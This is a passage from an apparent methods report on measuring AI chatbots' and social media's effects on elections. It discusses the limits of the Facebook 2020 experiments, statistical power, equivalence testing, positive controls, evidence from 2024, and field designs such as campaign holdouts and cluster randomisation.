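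In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people $150 to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the vote, and paid a control group $25 to leave for one week. The effects on polarisation, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, by 2.6 points according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

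Sceptics can reasonably cite these results as evidence that changing a person's feed for a few weeks has little effect on their politics. It is disputed whether the results also show that social media has little effect on politics as a whole. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month at the time, and only about one in 10,000 of them took part in the experiment on like-minded sources, so the two groups can hardly have influenced each other. The interference came from people outside the experiment. A participant's feed still consisted of posts by friends whose own feeds had not changed, and people who left Facebook could still use WhatsApp and Messenger and talk to friends who had stayed.

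Such an experiment estimates what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's does not. If a platform changed every feed, people might also post different things. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes this limitation of the feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which US politicians' incivility on Twitter rose by 23%, partly because rude tweets earned approval. Voters in both groups of an experiment would see those politicians, so comparing the groups could miss the effect of their incivility.

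The participants were also self-selected. Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis, fewer than one in 500. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but volunteers who will give up Facebook for $150 may still behave differently from people who ignored the invitation. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, party, education and activity, but weighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

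### A control group that changed halfway through

Guess and colleagues also found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed. Some readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed this conclusion because Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes in response to false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the algorithmic feed, which was the experiment's control condition.

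Bagchi and colleagues used a different set of Facebook data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. A little over half of the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December, fell within that period. They argue that the temporary measures could explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

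The original researchers replied that their results had always referred to the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had warned a different one might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

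The random assignment was sound, so the experiment correctly compared a newest-first feed with the feed Facebook was showing everyone else that autumn, but it can't establish how the algorithm performs in an ordinary month. The critics' 24% is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares one period with another and has no control group. The supply of false stories also changed after election day, which Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge could have affected their figure. Their critique weakens the finding about misinformation in the feed more than it weakens the finding that attitudes did not change, but it makes both harder to apply to other periods.

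### Campaigns and journalists react

Meta changed its feed because it expected harm, and this sort of reaction makes the harm difficult to measure. If the emergency measures worked, the records from that winter show how much misinformation people saw after Meta intervened, not how much they would have seen otherwise.

Rival campaigns react too, sometimes in places the original message never reached. Suppose a campaign's chatbot wins it 10,000 votes in one county. The rival campaign responds by bringing in volunteers from the county next door to get its supporters to the polls. The volunteers make up for 8,000 of the lost votes, but the rival loses 3,000 votes next door because they are away. The chatbot's campaign is now 2,000 votes better off in the first county and 3,000 better off next door, where it didn't use the chatbot. An analyst who compared the two counties would conclude that the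 chatbot had lost the campaign 1,000 votes, when the campaign had gained 5,000 overall.

Conversely, news coverage can give an otherwise ineffective campaign an effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation of 2016 may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful" and so leading some to doubt the election. Those doubts could reach people who had never seen a Russian post, so comparing Twitter users who had more such posts in their timelines with those who had fewer would miss them. If deepfakes reduce trust mainly through news stories about deepfakes, records of who watched the videos will miss most of that effect too.

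### Harms that take years

Trust usually changes slowly and for many reasons. Suppose the share of people who trust the news falls from 40% to 34% during the five years in which chatbots become common. Those years might also include a recession, a disputed election and the closure of hundreds of local newspapers. By the end, almost everyone has seen AI-generated content, so researchers have no unexposed group for comparison.

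An experiment can rule out other causes, but it rarely lasts long enough. Allcott and colleagues could measure the effect of only five additional weeks away from a platform that many participants had used for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such studies to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would speak the language as well as before, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, a belief acquired over ten years may survive a short break from its source.

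The experiment on like-minded sources has the same limit. Its researchers say that it can't capture cumulative effects over years, and that reducing like-minded content might not lower polarisation as much as adding more would raise it. They found no evidence that the effect differed between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago. That counts a little against a slow build-up, but if years of use had changed people permanently, a three-month reduction would have no effect on any of them.

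The choice of survey questions also matters. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* reports that an internal Facebook study found that even large changes to the algorithm did not alter people's overall sense of well-being. The study concluded that surveys should instead ask about specific experiences, since these might add up over time. For AI, a survey could ask whether people had dismissed a genuine video as fake in the past month. Their answers would probably change sooner than general trust in the media, but would still not identify the cause.

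Bak-Coleman and colleagues respond to these problems by giving more weight to agreement between different kinds of study. If studies that rely on different assumptions reach the same conclusion, a mistake in one assumption is unlikely to explain all the results. This argument is sound as long as the assumptions differ. In the Facebook advertising data, matching and double machine learning both gave large estimates of the ads' effect. Both estimates were too high because both methods assumed that the recorded data captured every relevant difference between users.

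### What better data would fix

Researchers often ask platforms and AI developers for more data. They are right to ask, but more data would help with some of these obstacles much more than others.

| Obstacle | What full records would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A single election | Nothing | Nobody can observe the same election without AI |
| Selection | Part of the bias in who sees an ad, if platforms logged every auction | Users' own reasons for asking a chatbot about politics |
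| Unrecorded exposure | Which posts people saw and what chatbots told them | Encrypted messages, models on private computers, spoken conversations |
| Interference | Who is in contact with whom online | Offline friendships, and whether friends influence each other or were alike from the start |
| Reactions | When and how a platform changed its own system | What rivals and journalists would have done otherwise |
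| Slow harms | Many years of each person's use | Other causes of the same trend |

A public log of changes to algorithms would be the quickest improvement. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had to register their plans in advance, while Facebook did not have to register changes to the feed they were studying. The exact timing and effect of most of the 63 measures are still not public. A log would have let everyone see when the control condition changed, though it would not have kept it constant. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset behind their critique since 2022.

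Records alone would still leave the problem of selection largely unsolved. Gordon and colleagues worked with data about as detailed as any platform keeps, and their better method still put the median effect on purchases at nearly five times the true figure. Researchers also need to randomize who sees what, which generally requires the platform's cooperation. Tucker and Allen (2025) say in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that platforms rarely give it.

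## How can an evaluator tell "no effect" from "an effect too small to detect"?

Randomising who sees what removes selection bias, but the groups will still differ by chance. If this noise is large compared with AI's effect, a study will probably get a null result, meaning an estimate that doesn't differ significantly from zero, even when the AI did change people's minds. An evaluator who gets a null result therefore has to work out whether the AI had little or no effect, or the study was too imprecise to detect one.

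Suppose the smallest shift in the vote that would matter is 0.5 percentage points, and three teams each test a different chatbot. The first team has 30,000 people per group and estimates a shift of 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.8, so it has found an effect. The second has 200,000 people per group and estimates 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4. Every value in that interval is smaller than 0.5, so this team has ruled out an effect large enough to matter. The third has 2,000 people per group and also estimates 0.1 points, but its interval runs from −3.0 to 3.2. Its result is inconclusive because the chatbot might do nothing or might shift the vote by three points.

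The teams with 200,000 and 2,000 people per group would both report "no statistically significant effect", which means only that the interval includes zero. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026), a note on research in finance, calls a result like the larger study's a bounded null and one like the smaller study's a vacuous null.

Researchers very often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of "no effect" in top economics journals, and 36% to 63% of those estimates failed even a lenient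 test of whether the effect was negligible.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter. With 10 million people per group, an estimate of 0.1 points would have an interval of about 0.06 to 0.14, which excludes both zero and half a point. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) therefore recommends asking separately whether an effect differs from zero and whether it is large enough to matter.

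### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Statistics Done Wrong's *Statistical power and underpowered statistics* explains it with a coin rigged to land heads 60% of the time. Six heads in ten flips wouldn't be suspicious, because a fair coin gives six or more 38% of the time. But a fair coin would almost never give 600 heads in 1,000 flips, so a long enough test would expose the rigging. Scientists are usually satisfied with 80% power, which means missing a real effect one time in five.

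For a yes/no outcome near 50%, such as the vote in a close two-candidate race, a study with 80% power and a 5% significance test needs roughly this many people:

people per group ≈ 3.92 ÷ (effect)²

The effect is written as a proportion, so one percentage point is 0.01. The 3.92 comes from 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no outcome at 50%, and it is doubled because both groups contribute noise. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

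| Effect to detect | People per group | People per group if earlier data explain 75% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 9,800 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 3.92 million | 980,000 |

The last column shows the benefit of having earlier data on participants. Someone who preferred a candidate in September will probably vote for that candidate in November. Adjusting for each person's earlier preference, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with starting attitudes, removes most of the differences between people and makes the chatbot's effect easier to detect. The required sample shrinks in proportion to the variation that the earlier data explain. The adjustment helps less when earlier answers predict the outcome poorly, as they might for a ballot measure that few people have heard of.

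Researchers can also solve the formula for a study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect it would detect with 80% power. With 1,000 people per group and no earlier data, this is 6.3 points. Such a study could easily miss an effect big enough to decide most close elections. If the true effect were half a point, the study's power would be 5.6%, hardly better than declaring an effect at random 5% of the time.

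Most quantitative research on politics has low statistical power. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues) covers more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles. Even on generous assumptions, the median analysis had about 10% power, and only about one test in ten reached 80%.

### Why advertisers struggle to measure their returns

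Companies with plenty of money and data have the same difficulty with ordinary ads. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The companies could link the ads to individual customers' purchases, and most of the campaigns reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

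In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, they had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, assuming half of each extra dollar of sales was profit. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. With 2 million people split evenly between two groups, the retailer would have about a 95% chance of detecting the 35 cents. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

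Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Nine would most likely have failed to detect any effect on sales even if the ads had paid for themselves. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return of more than 100 percentage points. A company could therefore estimate its profit at exactly zero and still not know whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% return. The researchers had already used past sales and other customer data to reduce the noise where they could.

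Votes are less noisy than sales because each person can cast only one. A half-point shift in a close race is about 0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.0047 for the retailer's 35-cent effect, so detecting it takes between a fifth and a quarter as many people. A shift of a tenth of a point is harder to detect than the retailer's effect. Votes are also harder to measure than sales, because retailers have receipts but ballots are secret, so researchers usually have to ask people how they voted.

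An alarming result from a small study deserves as much suspicion as a reassuring one. Lewis and Rao point out that when a study with low power finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too large. In the study with 1,000 people per group, only an estimate of at least 4.4 points counts as significant. If the true effect is half a point, every significant estimate is therefore at least eight times too large, and about a quarter of them point in the wrong direction.

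### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

No experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest one that would matter for the decision at hand. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the most common version of the test, which works like this if the smallest effect of interest is half a point:

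1. Before seeing the data, the evaluator sets bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 points.
2. The evaluator assumes that the chatbot moved the vote at least half a point towards the candidate, and calculates how likely an estimate as low as the observed one would then be. If the probability is below 5%, the evaluator rejects the assumption.
3. The evaluator does the same for a movement of at least half a point away from the candidate.
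4. If the data reject both assumptions, the evaluator concludes that the effect lies between the bounds. If either assumption survives, the test has not ruled out an effect that matters.

Suppose each group has 171,000 people, and 50.1% of the treatment group and 50.0% of the control group vote for the candidate. The estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points. If the true effect were 0.5 points or more, an estimate of 0.1 or lower would occur at most 1% of the time. If the true effect were −0.5 or less, an estimate of 0.1 or higher would be even rarer. The evaluator can therefore rule out an effect of half a point or more in either direction. With the same percentages but only 20,000 people per group, an estimate of 0.1 or lower would occur about 21% of the time if the true effect were 0.5, so the result would be inconclusive.

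The evaluator can get the same answer more quickly by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether all of it lies between the bounds. The interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 in the larger study and from −0.7 to 0.9 in the smaller one. It is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests is one-sided and allows a 5% error rate. The overall risk of wrongly declaring an effect negligible is still no more than 5%, because the true effect can't be beyond both bounds at once.

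An evaluator needs 171,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of half a point if the true effect is zero. This number comes from Lakens's formula, 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.005². It is slightly more than the 156,800 per group needed to detect an effect of half a point. The total is 342,000 people, over four times as many as took part in the 707-issue experiments. If the true effect is small but not zero, the evaluator needs even more people. With a true effect of 0.2 points, 171,000 per group would give only a 54% chance of ruling out half a point.

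### Who should choose the smallest effect of interest?

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on its bounds. According to *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), bounds that are too narrow leave the test with little power, bounds that are too wide make a finding of equivalence meaningless, and it is unclear how much bias results from choosing them after seeing the data. For example, an evaluator who has seen an interval of −0.8 to 0.7 points could easily find reasons why only effects above one point matter.

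Tan wants researchers to state the smallest effect that would matter before they state their results, to express it in the units of the decision, and to say where it came from. Some critics regard any such threshold as mere opinion. Tan replies that people who read a nonsignificant result as "no effect" have also chosen a threshold without noticing, because they treat every effect inside the confidence interval as unimportant, however wide the interval is. Readers can at least argue with a stated threshold.

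Where there is no theoretical or practical basis for a threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to study. That may be reasonable for a psychologist exploring a new theory, but it would be a bad rule for testing whether a product is safe, because the less a developer spent on its study, the larger the effect it could dismiss as negligible. A study with 100 people per group, for example, would have bounds of about 0.41 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points of the vote in a close race.

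Medicine has better precedents for setting a threshold. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes how researchers set one for lower back pain by asking patients. On a 100-millimetre pain scale, patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres. According to the article introducing *baymedr*, a statistics package for medical trials, choosing the threshold isn't a statistical question, and the choice should come from experts in the field or from regulatory guidelines.

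For elections, an electoral authority or another public body seems the best choice to set the threshold after consulting the parties and researchers, because developers benefit from wide bounds and campaigners against AI benefit from narrow ones. The authority could start from the margins of past elections. If it wanted to protect races decided by one percentage point, it would set the threshold at a net half a percentage point of voters switching sides, since each switch counts twice in the margin.

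That threshold applies to the whole electorate, so an evaluator studying chatbot users has to convert it. If a chatbot reaches 10% of voters, a half-point shift in the electorate requires a lasting 5-point shift among the people it reaches. Ruling out a 5-point shift takes about 1,700 people per group, again assuming a true effect of zero. If the chatbot reaches half of all voters, the equivalent shift is 1 point and the study needs about 43,000 people per group. The evaluator can therefore run a much smaller study by focusing on users, as long as the estimate of the chatbot's reach is right and participants report their votes close to election day. If more people start using the chatbot, the evaluator may need a larger study.

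### What published null results rule out

The experiments with expert persuaders produced several null results. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget, timetable and the Prolific pool allowed, rather than choosing a sample size to detect a particular effect. The 95% intervals show which effect sizes each null result rules out.

| Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Ruled out | Still possible |
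|---|---|---|---|
| AI at human speed, compared with coached debaters | 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) | A 2-point lead for either side | A 1-point lead for either side |
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | 1.0 points (−0.5 to 2.5) | A 1-point loss from coaching | No gain, or a 2-point gain |
| Human persuaders after 5 to 10 months, compared with neutral chat | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | A remaining effect of 2 points | No remaining effect, or 1.5 points |
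| AI compared with canvassers, new donation after 4.5 months | 1.4p (−2.2p to 5.0p) | A 6p lead for AI | A 4p lead for AI, or a 2p lead for canvassers |

The comparison between the debaters and AI at human speed is the most informative. Without the limits on speed and length, AI had led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, and the interval for AI at human speed clearly excludes a lead that large. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the coached debaters could "tie" the slower AI. That is fair if differences below 2 points don't matter, but the result is inconclusive if a 1-point difference matters, because even the narrower 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.3.

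The donation result is easier to misread. The later interval rules out a gap above 5p, so at least two thirds of AI's initial 14.7p lead had gone. But 5p is still large compared with the canvassers' initial effect of 6.6p, and a charity that raises money from millions of people would care about a much smaller gap. This null result is therefore too imprecise to show that AI and canvassers ended up equally effective. It also can't show that neither had a lasting effect, because it compares them only with each other.

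Coaching is an example of what Tan calls a split verdict. The study ruled out coaching making the debaters noticeably worse, but it did not rule out a worthwhile improvement. Saying "coaching had no effect" would therefore be accurate only if it meant that coaching did no noticeable harm.

Researchers should compare two groups directly, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when the data don't establish a difference between them. At the long follow-up, AI's remaining effect was significant and the human persuaders' was not, but their intervals overlapped. The direct comparison did establish a difference: AI's remaining effect was 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4).

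### Positive controls

A narrow interval around zero is convincing only if the study would have detected an effect. Suppose a chatbot would shift the vote by 0.6 points among people who read its messages, but half the participants leave the window open and do something else. The average effect falls to 0.3 points, so a large enough study will rule out an average effect of half a point, even though the effect on people who read the messages is larger than that. Noise makes an equivalence test harder to pass because it widens the interval, but inattention, badly chosen questions and delivery failures can make it easier to pass by pulling the estimate towards zero.

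Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US version of the international guideline ICH E10, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't show that it does. The guideline recommends a trial with three groups, one given the new drug, one a placebo and one a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was probably able to detect an effect and the new drug failed. If the known drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial can't show whether the new one works.

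The known drug is a positive control, a treatment with a known effect that researchers include to show that their study can detect effects of that kind. For the same reason, the guideline says that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does. The FDA also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to prevent the errors that hide one. A developer testing whether its own chatbot is harmless would be in the same position.

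Chemists have a similar idea, the limit of detection, which is the smallest amount of a substance that a method can reliably distinguish from none. For example, a laboratory that finds no lead in drinking water reports "below 1 microgram per litre" instead of "no lead". To check the method, the laboratory can add a known amount of lead to a sample and see whether the instrument detects it. A persuasion study could report null results the same way, for example as "no shift larger than half a point".

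A positive control for a persuasion study would be a third group that receives a message with a known effect. The message should reach people through the same channel as the chatbot, and researchers should measure the same outcome after the same delay. The message's known effect should be close to the smallest effect of interest, because a study that can detect a 13-point shift might still miss a half-point shift.

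Researchers could produce a small average effect by showing a strong message to only part of a group. The campaign video about college fees in Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment still raised support for the policy by roughly 5 points after five weeks. If a new five-week study showed the video to a random tenth of its positive-control group and neutral material to the rest, the group's average support should rise by about half a point. An analyst who didn't know who had seen the video would then try to detect that rise. If the analyst succeeded and the interval for the chatbot's effect lay within the bounds, the null result would be much more convincing. The positive control would make the study more expensive, since it needs about as many people as the other two groups.

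This would work for opinions about policies, and a reminder to vote could serve as the control in a study of turnout. Votes for president are harder because Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that no message affects them reliably enough to serve as a benchmark. Drug trials for depression have a milder version of this problem, since even drugs that clearly work often fail to beat a placebo. Researchers can still take an existing dataset, switch half a percent of the recorded votes in the treatment group from one candidate to the other, and check whether their analysis detects the change. This tests the statistics, but not whether participants read the messages or reported their votes honestly.

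### How far should a null result change someone's mind?

A null result should change beliefs more if the study had a good chance of finding the effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot shifts the vote by half a point and a 70% chance that it does nothing. A study with 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate then finds no significant effect.

In 1,000 such cases, the effect is real in 300, and the study misses 240 of them (80%). There is no effect in the other 700, and the study correctly finds nothing in 665 of them (95%). Of the 905 null results, 240 hide a real effect, so after a null result the person should put the probability of a real effect at 240 ÷ 905, or about 27%, barely below the initial 30%. With 90% power, the study would miss only 30 of the 300 real effects, and the probability would fall to 30 ÷ 695, or about 4%.

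| Belief in the effect before the study | After a null result with 20% power | After a null result with 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 27% | 4% |
| 60% | 56% | 14% |

A sceptic who puts the chance of an effect at 10% and a worried person who puts it at 60% will still disagree almost as much after the weak study. After the strong one, both should think the effect unlikely. Several weak studies can add up to stronger evidence. Five independent null results with 20% power would lower a 30% estimate to about 15%, but only if the studies don't share a flaw that hides the effect.

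*On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018) argues that a significant result from a very large dataset may carry little information, because few people believed the effect was exactly zero and a huge study can detect a trivial one. A null result from such a dataset is more surprising and often more informative. Journals and newspapers that ignore null results from large studies may therefore omit some of the best evidence on AI persuasion.

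### Did AI have no effect on the 2024 elections?

Nobody has found that AI affected the result of a national election in 2024. The evaluator has to decide whether the evidence rules out an effect large enough to matter or is inconclusive.

Summaries of the 2024 elections often sound as if they have ruled out an effect of AI. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* says there is "no evidence to suggest a widespread effect" with a meaningful impact on results. The Alan Turing Institute's researchers, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, had found no evidence before the US vote that AI-enabled disinformation had "measurably altered" an election result. Both statements may be true, but neither gives a confidence interval or a minimum detectable effect. A reviewer who counts viral deepfakes would write the same sentence whether AI had shifted the vote by half a point or not at all. That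 sentence therefore shouldn't change anyone's belief in a half-point shift, just as a null result shouldn't when the study has no more power than its false-positive rate.

Given the counts, a flood of deceptive deepfakes is unlikely, but the counts are weaker evidence about less visible content. Mia Hoffmann, quoted in CSET's *AI's underwhelming impact on the 2024 elections*, says AI's influence on voters is hard to establish partly because Twitter ended free access to its data and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram.

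Sceptics have a better argument, which multiplies the share of people exposed by the effect measured in experiments. In the survey by Ejaz and colleagues, 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information in 2024. Lin and colleagues' chatbots each shifted preferences between the US candidates by about 1.5 points. If all those users had talked to a chatbot instructed to favour the same candidate, and none of the effect had faded, the average shift across the electorate would have been about 0.1 points. Even with the Canadian effect of 5 points, it would have been only 0.35. A half-point shift from chatbots in 2024 therefore looks unlikely. But this calculation relies on one survey and a few experiments, it covers only chatbots, and a shift of 0.1 points could still decide an exceptionally close race.

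It is still unknown whether there was a half-point effect on the overall vote. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* similarly argues that there is too little data to call 2024 the "AI election that wasn't", although the worst predictions did not come true.

The evidence on trust is also inconclusive. R Street Institute reports that the share of US voters who thought the election was run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024, mostly because Republicans regained confidence when Trump won. Confidence among voters as a whole didn't collapse, but an evaluator can't tell whether the figure would have been 90% without AI, because there was no unexposed group for comparison.

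## Which study designs could measure effects in real populations?

Researchers can create the unexposed group that the 2024 elections lacked, but they have to arrange it before people vote. A campaign can leave out randomly chosen voters, a developer can launch a feature in some regions before others, and a university can pay people to use or avoid a chatbot. These designs compare different groups, so they estimate different effects.

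### Following a whole campaign

In the most direct design, a campaign lists the voters it wants to reach, randomly removes some of them and contacts the rest as planned. After the election, researchers look up both groups in the voter file, a register that shows who voted in each US election but not for whom. The difference in turnout is the effect of staying on the campaign's list.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million advertising campaign against Donald Trump in 2020. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, ran the ads for eight months in five battleground states. The researchers compared 1,711,547 voters on Acronym's list with 287,735 whom it had left out.

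Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17), and an equivalence test ruled out an average effect larger than a third of a point. The ads raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. This 0.7-point gap was only just statistically significant, and the researchers added the comparison to their plan after seeing early-voting data, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

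Facebook could match only about 60% of the treatment group to accounts, so many people on the list never saw an ad. If the ads affected only the people they could reach, the estimated effect on those people is the overall estimate divided by 0.6, or −0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.3. The trial therefore can't rule out that the ads lowered turnout among those people by a third of a point.

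The control group still saw other campaigns' ads. Acronym accounted for 0.68% of spending on federal races on Facebook during the experiment, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which lists five corrections that don't change the conclusions. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding one campaign to a crowded race, not the effect of political advertising as a whole.

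Because ballots are secret, researchers who measure only turnout would miss a campaign that changed many votes without changing turnout. They can survey some of the voters to fill this gap. In a field experiment with about 148,000 sceptical conservatives around Houston, roughly half received videos, text messages and postcards about how officials protect Texas elections. The researchers measured turnout for everyone and trust for about 6,400 people who answered a survey. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that the campaign did not increase trust. With 3,200 people per group and a yes/no question, such a survey can reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 percentage points or more.

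### AI texting campaigns

The same design would work for chatbots, and campaigns already run programmes that could use it. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, an advocacy group used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but the article mentions no control group, so the texts may not have affected the result.

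CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns tried AI texting before the midterms. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026), a partner at one texting company says that 5–10% of people respond, and that the company has sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, though some people may have received several texts. These figures come from a company selling the service, and they measure replies, not votes. Companies also told NPR that their clients dislike publicity, so a campaign could run a controlled trial and never publish it.

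If the Wisconsin group had left 220,000 of its 1.1 million voters untexted, the study could have detected an average effect as small as about 0.33 points, given turnout near 50%. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*, ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms, so even a trial this large might miss an effect of the usual size. An effect of the chatbot conversations would be even harder to detect because fewer than 1% of people replied. The chatbot would have to raise turnout among those people by about 36 points to move the average by 0.33.

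It would be better to randomise people after they reply. Half of the 10,000 would get the persuasive chatbot, and the other half a chatbot that only explains where and when to vote. Everyone compared would already have answered a text, and the study could detect a turnout difference of about 2.8 points. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) used a similar design. Canvassers discussed prejudice against transgender people with some of the people who came to the door, and recycling with others.

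### Randomising areas instead of people

When researchers randomise individuals, they miss effects that spread to friends in the control group. If they randomise whole towns, most conversations between neighbours take place within the same study group, so the comparison includes the effects of those conversations. Election officials also publish votes by area, so researchers can see which candidate gained without surveying voters.

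The cost is precision. People in the same town resemble each other and hear the same local news, so 1,000 voters from one town provide less information than 1,000 voters from all over the country. The design effect is the factor by which the required sample grows:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people the study measures in each area, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation in the outcome that comes from differences between areas. Suppose a study that randomised individuals would need 156,800 people per group to detect a half-point shift. If it randomises towns instead, measuring 1,000 voters in each, and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The study then needs about 1.72 million people per group, or 1,723 towns.

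Measuring more people in the same towns soon adds little precision. With 100 towns per group and a ρ of 0.01, the data can never be more informative than a sample of 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 independent voters per group, even if every town has a million inhabitants. Such a study can't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 2 points. A ρ of 0.01 is optimistic for raw votes, because some towns lean heavily to one party. Researchers can reduce ρ by comparing each town's result with its result at the previous election.

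*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials of ads meant to register more voters from under-registered groups. Two trials assigned the ads at an aggregate level, and the third assigned them to individuals. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement, but the researchers found no effect on registrations in any trial. Clicks and replies are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the outcome.

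Randomizing households requires a smaller sample than randomizing larger groups. With two voters in each household and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is only 1.4. The design also captures the effects of conversations between people who live together, which can be large. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) found that when a canvasser persuaded the person who answered the door to vote, about 60% of the effect passed to the other voter in the home.

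### Varying the share of people treated

Randomising areas shows the combined effect of hearing a message directly and hearing it from others. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) sets out two-stage randomisation to separate the two. Researchers first randomly assign each area a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in each area gets the treatment. Hudgens and Halloran had vaccines in mind, which can protect people who never receive them.

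Suppose a chatbot talks to 10% of voters in some towns and 60% in others, and average support for a policy ends up as follows.

| Towns | Talked to the chatbot | Did not | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% treated | 52.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| 60% treated | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 |

In both kinds of town, people who talked to the chatbot are 2 points more supportive than people who didn't. This is the direct effect, the only one an ordinary experiment would find. People who never talked to the chatbot are 1 point more supportive in the towns where more of their neighbours did, which is the spillover effect. The overall effect of raising the share of people who talk to the chatbot from 10% to 60% is the difference between the two town averages, which is also 2 points. Of the three, the overall effect is closest to the population effect.

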